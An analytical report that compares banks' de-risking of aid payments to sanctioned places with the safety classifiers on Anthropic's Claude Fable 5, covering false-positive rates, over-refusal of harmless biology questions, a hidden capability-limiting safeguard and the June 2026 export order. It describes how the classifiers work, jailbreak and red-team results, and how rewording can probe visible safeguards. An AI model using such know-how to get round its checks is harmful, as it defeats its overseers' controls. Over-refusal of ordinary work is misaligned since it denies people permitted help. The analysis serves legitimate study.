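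If AI companies act as the banks did, they will drop a whole category of users or requests when separating the harmful from the harmless costs more than the category brings in, even if nearly all of it is harmless. They would reopen the category when checking becomes cheap or the users become valuable enough to justify the cost. Warnings against blanket refusals would probably change little by themselves. An early test came in June 2026, when an order about users' nationality led to Claude Fable 5 being shut off for everyone.

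## Aid organisations, sanctions exemptions and blocked payments

Unlike many Somali money transfer companies, most aid organisations have kept their bank accounts, but banks often delay or refuse their payments to places under sanctions. In December 2022 the UN Security Council declared that such payments do not violate its asset freezes. Some large organisations then found transfers easier, while many others noticed no change. A bank usually can't tell from a payment message that an exemption applies, and it risks a penalty if it wrongly assumes one does.

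### One payment through three banks

Suppose an American charity wants to pay a supplier in Damascus $50,000 for hospital fuel. The charity's bank screens the payment first. It has no direct link to the supplier's bank, so it sends the money through a correspondent bank, which screens the payment again. The supplier's bank runs a third check before crediting the money. Any of the three banks can reject the payment or hold it while asking questions. If the correspondent has a question, it asks the charity's bank, which asks the charity, and the answer comes back the same way.

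If a charity's payments must pass through three banks, and each bank independently passes 80% of them, about 51% arrive. If the charity persuades its own bank to pass every payment, the figure rises to 64%, because the other two banks have never dealt with the charity and still pass 80% each.

None of the banks earns much by letting the payment through. For each of them, the sum is roughly:

**process the payment only if fee > cost of checking + (chance that it is still prohibited × penalty)**

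Suppose each bank earns $20 from a charity's payment and a proper check takes $60 of staff time. A bank that checks loses $40 even if the payment is lawful. If it skips the check and expects the maximum US penalty of $377,700 for a mistake, it makes money on average only if fewer than about one such payment in 19,000 is prohibited. The charity's own bank may accept a small loss to keep a customer, but the correspondent bank has no such reason. ODI, a British think tank, similarly linked banks' decisions to drop aid organisations to growing penalties and low profits.

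In *International and Domestic Implications of De-Risking*, Eckert (2018) told a US congressional subcommittee about a Syrian hospital that reportedly ran out of fuel because of long delays in sending the money for it. Patients suffered severe complications, and some were thought to have died. Another charity tried to move $2 million from the US to the UK for a winter aid project in Syria, and the transfer was refused after six months. Eckert didn't name the charities or the banks, so we can't tell which bank caused each delay.

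### The 2017 survey of American charities

Eckert led the first study to measure how common these problems were, the Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017). Tax records showed 8,665 American nonprofits working abroad. Researchers at George Mason University took a random sample and interviewed 305 by telephone, with a margin of error of 5.4 percentage points. Two thirds said they had trouble with banking.

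| Problem | Share of nonprofits | Implied number in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed wire transfers | 37% | 3,200 |
| Higher fees | 33% | 2,900 |
| Unusual requests for documents | 26% | 2,300 |
| Refusal to open an account | 10% | 900 |
| Account closure | 6% | 500 |

Closures were the rarest problem, though often the most damaging. The 6% is only about 18 of the charities interviewed, so the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 9%.

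The two-thirds figure includes both charities whose banks had raised their transfer fees and charities that had lost their accounts. Only 15% had problems constantly or regularly, and another 31% had them occasionally. The survey had no comparison group of businesses sending money to the same countries, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from being a charity. Eckert's team did not blame all of the problems on sanctions and terrorism rules.

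A random sample is much better evidence than a collection of complaints. The problems were not limited to war zones. Smaller organisations were almost twice as likely to get unusual requests for documents, and those with ten or fewer employees had the most difficulty opening accounts. When money could not get through in time, 42% of organisations carried or sent cash, which is more dangerous for staff.

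### Local, women-led and Muslim organisations

An average for all American charities can hide groups with much worse problems. *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations* (Spencer and Alderson, 2025), an ODI paper, summarises a closed meeting held in December 2024. Participants said that local organisations in high-risk countries often lack the staff to meet banks' demands and rely on the UN or a large international charity to receive money for them.

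A representative of a women-led Syrian peacebuilding group told a meeting that the group had set up in several countries but could open only one bank account. In her experience, banks closed an account once they learned what the group funded. The meeting's participants were not a representative sample, so her experience shows that this can happen, but not how often.

In a survey of the Muslim Charities Forum's members, 68% had found it difficult to open an account, and 42% had at some point lost all their banking services, compared with a 6% closure rate in the American survey. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, and Spencer and Alderson don't say how many charities answered the Forum's. Closures seem to have been common among the Forum's members, though they may have been rare for American charities in general.

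The filters may be part of the explanation. According to Spencer and Alderson, a payment that contains the word "Islamic" or "Muslim" along with a word for a high-risk place or group often triggers extra scrutiny or a hold. A charity can't do much about this if its own name contains one of the words.

Banks often don't explain their decisions. Participants reported that banks had held transfers and closed accounts without giving a clear reason, and that firms selling screening data didn't reveal their sources. A charity that doesn't know which name, word or bank stopped its payment can't tell whether to send a document, correct an address or try another route. Banks sometimes have a good reason for silence, since many countries forbid them to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion. But the charity then can't tell a false alarm from a real suspicion.

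### Resolution 2664 and the American licences

Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted on 9 December 2022, allows specified kinds of humanitarian organisation to provide money and goods needed to deliver timely aid or support basic human needs, even where an asset freeze would otherwise forbid it. Ireland and the US introduced the resolution, and 14 of the Council's 15 members voted for it (Chatham House, *Humanitarian exceptions*, 2022).

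The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) quotes the humanitarian exemption, which permits the "provision, processing or payment of funds". The word "processing" covers the bank's part in a transfer as well as the charity's. The exemption had no end date for most UN sanctions, but it was to last two years for those against Islamic State and al-Qaida. Resolution 2761 removed that limit in December 2024.

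Aid organisations in areas of Yemen and north-west Syria controlled by listed groups couldn't avoid some payments to those groups, such as utility taxes on their offices and income tax for staff (The Global Observatory, *One Year On*, 2023). The exemption in Resolution 2664 lets organisations make such payments without violating UN sanctions.

But it applies only to the UN's own asset freezes. Banks must also follow national sanctions, terrorism laws and money-laundering rules. The US amended its general licences in parallel, according to CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*. A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions make a payment without applying first, which can save a lot of time. Eckert described a charity whose individual licence for a Sudanese orphanage programme expired before the programme was finished, and the renewal took five years.

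Even the UN exemption is not simple for a bank employee with a queue of alerts to apply. Harvard Law School PILAC's *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) calls the obligations the exemption creates "notably complex".

### Did payments get through?

CSIS reports that the Norwegian Refugee Council, one of the largest aid organisations, recorded 40% less de-risking by banks in the first nine months after the resolution. The Global Observatory mentions one organisation that faced fewer bank investigations, but cautions that it is hard to credit the resolution alone. The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) concluded that the resolution had already improved access to financial services.

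Other organisations noticed less change. In an October 2024 survey of just 23 respondents, included in Spencer and Alderson's paper, about 80% knew of the resolution, but only 10% (about two organisations) had seen any change in the difficulty of transferring funds. More than half were unsure whether the resolution had affected their work.

Payments to Syria remained slow in 2023. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations on strengthening national tri-sector groups* says that 32% of them arrived between three and ten months late. The main sanctions on Syria were American and European, so a UN resolution alone could not have cleared the payments.

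Syria also had temporary exemptions. The National's *Agencies struggling to deliver humanitarian aid in Syria despite sanction exemptions* (2023) reports on a survey of 33 international organisations based in Damascus. About five of them (15%) had seen transfers from headquarters improve. One of these, the Norwegian Refugee Council, received euros for the first time in years. Banks were reluctant to change their procedures for an exemption that might expire in six months.

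These figures are fairly consistent with each other, though none is strong evidence on its own and most come from organisations that wanted the exemptions to continue. The clearest gains went to a large organisation that banks already knew and that could afford to prove what its payments were for. IMPACT, a research group working on Syria, likewise found that smaller organisations suffered more, partly because larger ones had bigger compliance teams.

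### Why an exemption may not reach the payment

Whether an exemption covers a payment depends on who is paying and what the money is for. A payment filter compares names and places, but it has no field that reliably shows the purpose. If the charity leaves the purpose out, the bank can't tell from the payment whether an exemption applies. If it writes "humanitarian aid for Syria" in the free-text line, the word "Syria" may raise an alert. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that merely mentioning Syria led to automatic rejections and account closures. Eckert found that the word was a red flag even when the money was for refugees in Turkey or Lebanon and the charity had government approval.

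A bank can't trust the free-text line alone, because a front organisation could type the same words. Contracts, invoices and registration papers would be better proof, but someone has to collect and read them, possibly at each of the three banks.

In the hospital fuel example, the exemption makes the payment lawful, so the bank should no longer have to count the penalty. But it must still spend $60 on the check to confirm this, and its fee is only $20. Refusing is therefore still the cheapest decision, because the bank loses $40 if it processes the payment, the same as if the payment had been lawful all along.

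The bank may also be held responsible if the charity's papers are false or the payment falls just outside the exemption. Scott Paul of Oxfam America complained in 2017 that regulators imposed "steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance".

Eckert suggested letting banks treat a government grant to a charity as sufficient proof, since the government has already vetted the recipient. If looking up the grant cost $5 instead of $60, the bank in the example would make $15 on the payment. She also proposed a safe harbour for banks that followed agreed checks in good faith, much like the promise that US agencies refused to give banks serving money transfer companies. The bank would need both measures, because without a safe harbour it might later be faulted for relying on the $5 check, and the payment would still be unprofitable if the safe harbour required $60 of checking.

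Some local charities receive money through a large charity that banks recognise, rather than directly. Spencer and Alderson describe this arrangement as among the most effective available, but it leaves local organisations dependent on bigger ones. Dutch banks have published a common standard for the information they need from charities, to make them easier to assess directly. Spencer and Alderson report that banks then lowered the risk ratings of many nonprofits.

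### Syria after sanctions relief

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the US removed most of its Syria sanctions, a much bigger change than adding exemptions. If the sanctions themselves had been the main obstacle, banks should have started to return. OFAC's *Promoting Accountability for Assad and Regional Stabilization Sanctions (PAARSS)* sets out most of the American steps, and EUAA's *International relations* records Syria's return to Swift.

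| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | US banks may open accounts for the Commercial Bank of Syria |
| 1 July 2025 | The US ends its Syria sanctions programme |
| November 2025 | Syria regains access to Swift |
| December 2025 | The US repeals the Caesar Act, which threatened foreign firms with sanctions |
| 24 August 2026 | The US removes Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |

OFAC states plainly that American banks may now open correspondent accounts with Syrian banks, as long as nobody involved is on the SDN List, but few seem to have done so quickly. In January, Chadwick and Hart (2026) reported in *Exploring Blockchain Options for Humanitarian Transactions into Syria* that over-compliance still frequently delayed or blocked aid organisations' transfers to Damascus. They expected the difficulties to continue for some time despite the sanctions relief. Their report recommends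 digital currencies as a way round the banks, so they had some reason to stress the problem. In March, Duarte-Peña (2026), who worked on sanctions for the UN's Syria envoy but was writing in a personal capacity, described the country in *Syria* as still largely cut off from global finance.

But Syria remained on the US terrorism list for almost 14 months after the main sanctions ended. The Bourse & Bazaar Foundation (2026), in *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria’s Economic Reintegration*, explains that banks feared both the prohibitions tied to the listing and lawsuits if their money ended up supporting an attack. Dalatey (2026), in *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle*, reports that the Syrian government considered the listing the last major barrier to investment. Hundreds of people and companies with links to Syria also remained under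 sanctions in March 2026, so banks still had to find out who owned a Syrian business.

The Syrian banks were another obstacle. A bank that opens a correspondent account relies partly on the other bank's checks. In The National's *Syria’s fractured banking sector poses new challenge for US regulators* (2025), a consultant said that after 14 years of isolation no one really knew what had happened inside the central bank. A US banker told New Lines Magazine's *Syria Quietly Reconnects to the Global Financial System* (2026) that normal banking would have to wait until the central bank could meet American rules and open an account at the Federal Reserve. It had done both by March 2026, but commercial banks still had to improve their own controls. Foreign banks that avoid them until then may be showing sensible caution rather than over-complying.

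The May 2025 permission also did little to lower costs. Al Majalla's *New Syria sanctions relief (and risks) explained* pointed out that it let American banks hold accounts for the Commercial Bank of Syria but did not ease the checks they had to make.

Western banks "remain shy" as of late November 2026, according to *Syria's Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector* (Domat, 2026). One exception came in October, when JPMorgan helped Syria issue a letter of credit to do business with the oil company Saudi Aramco, its first in more than ten years. Turkish and Jordanian banks had applied for licences, and Qatar's QNB, which had kept its licence through the war, had started to handle international Mastercard payments.

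Income from a deal with Saudi Aramco can presumably cover extensive checks, and banks from nearby countries have more business to gain. This fits the idea that banks return first where the income covers the cost of checks, which would put a charity sending $50,000 at a disadvantage. But only three months had passed since the terrorism listing ended, so it is too early to tell how much of the remaining reluctance is habit.

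### Unclear guidance and diverted aid

Banks say they would handle more aid payments if they knew what regulators wanted. Jaeger's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* summarises the views of experts from 15 international financial institutions. They complained that humanitarian exemptions differ between countries and use confusing language, and that terrorism laws don't always contain matching exemptions. They also said bank supervisors know little about the exemptions and tolerate no mistakes.

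Regulators reply that refusing every charity misapplies their approach. The FATF tells banks to judge risk and respond in proportion, and has warned them not to treat all nonprofits as high risk just because they work with cash or in countries in great need. US officials have said they don't expect banks to be infallible. This failed to reassure banks, and Eckert's interviews suggest the reason was that they saw a gap between what senior officials said and how the examiners who visited them behaved.

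The regulators are right about the principle, but under strict liability a bank can correctly judge a risk to be small and still face a penalty when the unlikely case occurs.

Some caution is justified, because armed groups can steal aid, tax it or set up false charities. A UK government assessment found very little known abuse of charities for terrorist financing, but significantly higher risk in some parts of the sector. According to an American assessment, sham organisations are a bigger threat than legitimate charities. The International Peace Institute found no reported evidence that Resolution 2664 had led to diversion. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who divert aid try to hide it and organisations that lose aid may not want to publicise it. The Security Council also knew that the resolution's exemption would let some money reach listed groups as taxes, and accepted this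 so that aid could continue.

Blocking a charity's payment doesn't necessarily keep money away from armed groups, because the charity may send cash instead, which the groups may find easier to take.

The prediction for AI companies is that written permission will help legitimate users only if the gate can identify who is covered and the company has some protection when it relies on that permission. A company may allow vaccine research in its usage policy, but a classifier that reads only the request can't verify whether a vaccine researcher wrote it. Vetted access for researchers could supply that information. Even then, if the company expects to be fully blamed if one verified user turns out to be dangerous, it has a reason to keep blocking the rest.

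## Claude Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a gate that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. In August the company retrained the gate, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The gate still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the people it redirected meant any harm, but probably very few did.

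Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers therefore account for most of the difference between the public product and the restricted one.

### What the classifiers check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity gate with two stages. A detector called a probe, which needs little compute, reads the model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The Federal Reserve researchers' cascade for matching names used the same idea. Because the probe reads activity inside Fable, Fable must start processing a request before this gate can stop it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* simplifies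 this by describing a flagged prompt as never reaching Fable.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check the user's latest message along with files, web search results, stored memory and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. A user who switches back to Fable after a block may trigger the classifiers again, because the original question is still in the conversation.

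Long tasks give the classifiers more evidence. In ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so they let earlier turns through. 10a Labs, an outside tester that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written, found that the classifiers reacted both to risky words and to the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared.

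In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when Claude Opus has answered in Fable's place. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

A false alarm can also cost the user money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before Fable had written anything. It charged separately for the Opus answer, less a small credit. The company says that charging for blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

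### A written rule instead of a list

Governments publish the lists that sanctions filters use, but Anthropic writes the rules for its own classifiers, which learn the boundary between allowed and prohibited content from examples. For cybersecurity, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and added variations that imitated jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a safeguard.

Banks can also clear a false sanctions match by checking a birth date, but a request to an AI contains no equivalent detail. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A drug developer and a poisoner could ask the same question about that venom. A bank that flags the wrong Mr Ramirez makes a factual mistake, whereas a classifier can apply its rules correctly and still stop a harmless person. An AI gate's precision can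 therefore mean either the share of flagged requests that fall under its rules or the share that come from someone who would do harm.

Earlier versions of the method refused few harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that its system raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) lowered the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. That rate is for the system in the 2026 paper and shouldn't be read as Fable's false positive rate.

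Those systems screened for a much narrower range of dangerous questions. At Fable's launch, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough. The technique can evidently be quite precise, so most of Fable's false alarms probably came from the range of questions Anthropic chose to cover.

### Harmless questions caught at launch

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If each session had 20 requests, all equally likely to trigger the safeguards, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests, five times the rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In practice, the flags were concentrated among people who asked about certain subjects.

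*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned early test, shows how concentrated they were. The tester gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, each in a separate session of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
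| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the questions Fable blocked was about natural selection in giraffes. Fable's overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The tester also stressed that Fable blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each, the difference could easily be chance. The result for high-school biology is more reliable because it agrees with Anthropic's statement that Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

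The computer security result is harder to interpret. The cyber classifiers may respond to hacking work rather than textbook knowledge of hacking, which would fit their training on long tasks.

*It blocked us at 'hello'* reports a complaint from Mike Famulare, who works at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Fable switched to Opus on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said the conversation contained no files. The checks also cover stored memory, so information about his work stored there might have triggered the switch, but this is a guess.

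In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a journalist describes asking Fable how misinformation about cancer spreads online. Fable switched to Opus and showed a notice that its safety measures "may flag safe, normal content as well".

The system card reports that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts in the areas its standard safety tests cover, so the model itself doesn't seem to have been the problem.

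### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The strongest objections at launch were to a different safeguard, aimed at people using Fable to build advanced AI models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original system card, which said the safeguard would limit Fable's effectiveness by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. Anthropic didn't plan to tell users when this happened. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

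If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users than average, so the share was probably smaller.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters but objected to the hidden one.

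Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs said the company had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. The company warned that making it visible would mean more false positives for a while.

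The explanation is plausible, because someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, points out that the 0.03% figure measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. A user who got a weakened answer could not have known whether the cause was the safeguard, a hard problem or a badly worded prompt. Before 2011, TransUnion's customers had a similar difficulty, because the bureau sold alerts about them but left those alerts out of their own copies of their files.

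Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals. Anthropic kept it, partly for national security reasons. For example, the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

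### What the safety margin is for

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses cybersecurity examples to explain the classifiers' safety margin. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which either a defender or an attacker might make. The safety margin is a further group of requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

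A wider margin reduces misses, as lowering the match threshold does in a bank's filter. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work only on requests close to the boundary, so if the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, the attacker gets only a harmless answer. Anthropic said at the end of June that the jailbreaks reported by then were of this minor kind.

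The safeguards as a whole made Fable harder to misuse for hacking. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get models to carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks but no universal jailbreak.

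Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still got answers to single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack. None of these tests compared a wide margin with a narrow one on the same model, so they can't show how much of the protection came from blocking harmless requests.

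### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with feedback from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that, in its own testing, biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. Users could now expect Fable to explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical tasks.

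Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic described these subjects as dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm, and said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure also suggests how imprecise the launch gate was. Suppose the launch gate sent 100 biology requests to Opus and the revised gate would send only 15 of them. If the revised gate catches everything it is meant to stop, then at most 15 of the 100 requests needed to be sent under the new rules. By that later standard, the launch gate's precision in biology was at most 15%, even if requests from legitimate virologists among those 15 count as correct catches.

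In September, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the result differently, saying that the classifiers fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the figure covers only those requests, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less, and the 15% ceiling doesn't follow. Neither announcement gives a detection rate. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

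On either reading, retraining removed far more false alarms than the record of instant payments would suggest. That record led to the prediction that verifying users would help more than retraining a classifier. The prediction was wrong for elementary biology, probably because a question about giraffes is harmless no matter who asks it. It may still hold for the virologists whom the August revision left out.

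The revision fits the prediction from the Somali bank accounts better. Anthropic blocked nearly a whole subject while it had no good way to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, and allowed much of it again when the retrained classifier could tell them apart.

### Fewer interruptions for programmers

The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic retrained after the June shutdown flagged more harmless coding requests. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than from the previous version on Fable 5.

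Part of that fall came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Requests to find vulnerabilities, which the classifier had been right to catch under the old rules, were no longer supposed to trigger the gate. Anthropic also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, but a fall in interventions doesn't show how much better the classifier had become at applying the same rule. Requests for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses, still went to Opus.

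Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

### How many flags were right?

The share of sessions flagged makes it possible to estimate precision without knowing the false positive rate:

**precision = (base rate × detection rate) / share of sessions flagged**

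Anthropic's launch figure for the share flagged is at most 5%. The base rates below are assumptions, because nobody has published how many Fable sessions involve someone trying to do serious harm. The table also assumes that the gate catches 99% of those sessions, which is close to its result on ExploitBench but probably too high for attackers who are trying to evade it. The last column assumes that flags fell by 85% in every category, which overstates the August improvement because it affected only biology.

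| Assumed share of harmful sessions | Precision with 5% of sessions flagged | Precision with 0.75% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2% (1 in 50) | about 13% (1 in 8) |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.2% (1 in 500) | about 1.3% (1 in 76) |
| 1 in 1 million | about 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | about 0.013% (1 in 7,600) |

Even if one session in 1,000 were malicious, which seems high for a product that students and programmers use every day, about 49 of every 50 flagged sessions at launch would have been false alarms. These estimates count flagging a harmless virologist as a false alarm. Precision could be many times higher if flagging anyone who asks about a restricted subject counted as correct.

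Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of flagged users who meant harm, or how many dangerous biology requests the gate missed before and after August. It could estimate that share by having people review a random sample of flagged conversations. At launch, it required all Fable traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. Judging intent from a conversation would be difficult, but even a rough figure would be more useful than the number of fallbacks.

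### Was blocking almost all of biology justified?

The case for a strict gate rests on what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included a specialist. Six teams are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise. Anthropic judged the risk that the model would lead to a catastrophic new weapon to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its earlier models. Under the first section's rule for weighing losses, a possible loss that large can justify stopping a virology question that is almost certainly innocent.

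The severity of a possible pandemic can't justify blocking the question about giraffes, because the answer is in any school textbook and would give an attacker nothing. The user lost little, since Opus could answer just as well. The serious losses fell on researchers who needed something Fable could do and Opus couldn't, and those requests also carry the greatest danger. Complaints about blocked homework therefore show that the gate was crude, but not that it did much damage.

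Blocking elementary biology mainly let Anthropic release Fable sooner. Anthropic said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and the August revision did take about two months. The earlier release gave the model to programmers and to Anthropic's sales team just over a week after the company had filed confidentially to go public. The danger of bioweapons explains why the gate had to be strict, but the decision to launch before Anthropic could make the gate more precise was partly commercial.

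In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Under that policy, Anthropic bears more of the cost of unfinished filters, because it can't sell a new model to the public while it waits.

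## The June 2026 order that shut off Claude Fable 5 for everyone

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the model off for everyone that evening. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
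|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have got past one of Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
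| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### An export licence for a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere, or risk civil and criminal penalties. US export rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

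Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

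Both uses were new, according to the law firm. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. The military-intelligence rule is also tied to particular countries, yet the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

### Why Americans lost access

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

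Blocking everyone outside the United States would not have satisfied the order, because it also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable running for 10 million people in the US, and only 1% of them were foreign nationals. Anthropic would then have given 100,000 people access that the order prohibited.

Business accounts were no easier to sort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer's internal tools and automated agents can send requests to Claude on behalf of employees and contractors whom Anthropic never sees. If 5% of Claude users at American companies were foreign, and they were spread at random, a company with 20 users would have a 36% chance of having no foreign users, and a company with 100 users would have less than a 1% chance.

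The lack of time caused much the same harm here as the ten-second deadline did in instant payments. With a few weeks, Anthropic could have asked people for passports, but that evening it could only disobey the order or refuse everyone.

The department's first concession was a second letter, dated 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees too, so Anthropic had to recognise only the organisation, not each employee's nationality. Fable was open to the general public, and the letter left its restrictions in place.

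### The government's reasons

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public explanation the next day. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

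Unnamed officials told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. At least five companies besides Amazon had contacted the administration. The officials did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. According to We Got This Covered, relaying a Politico report, an official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

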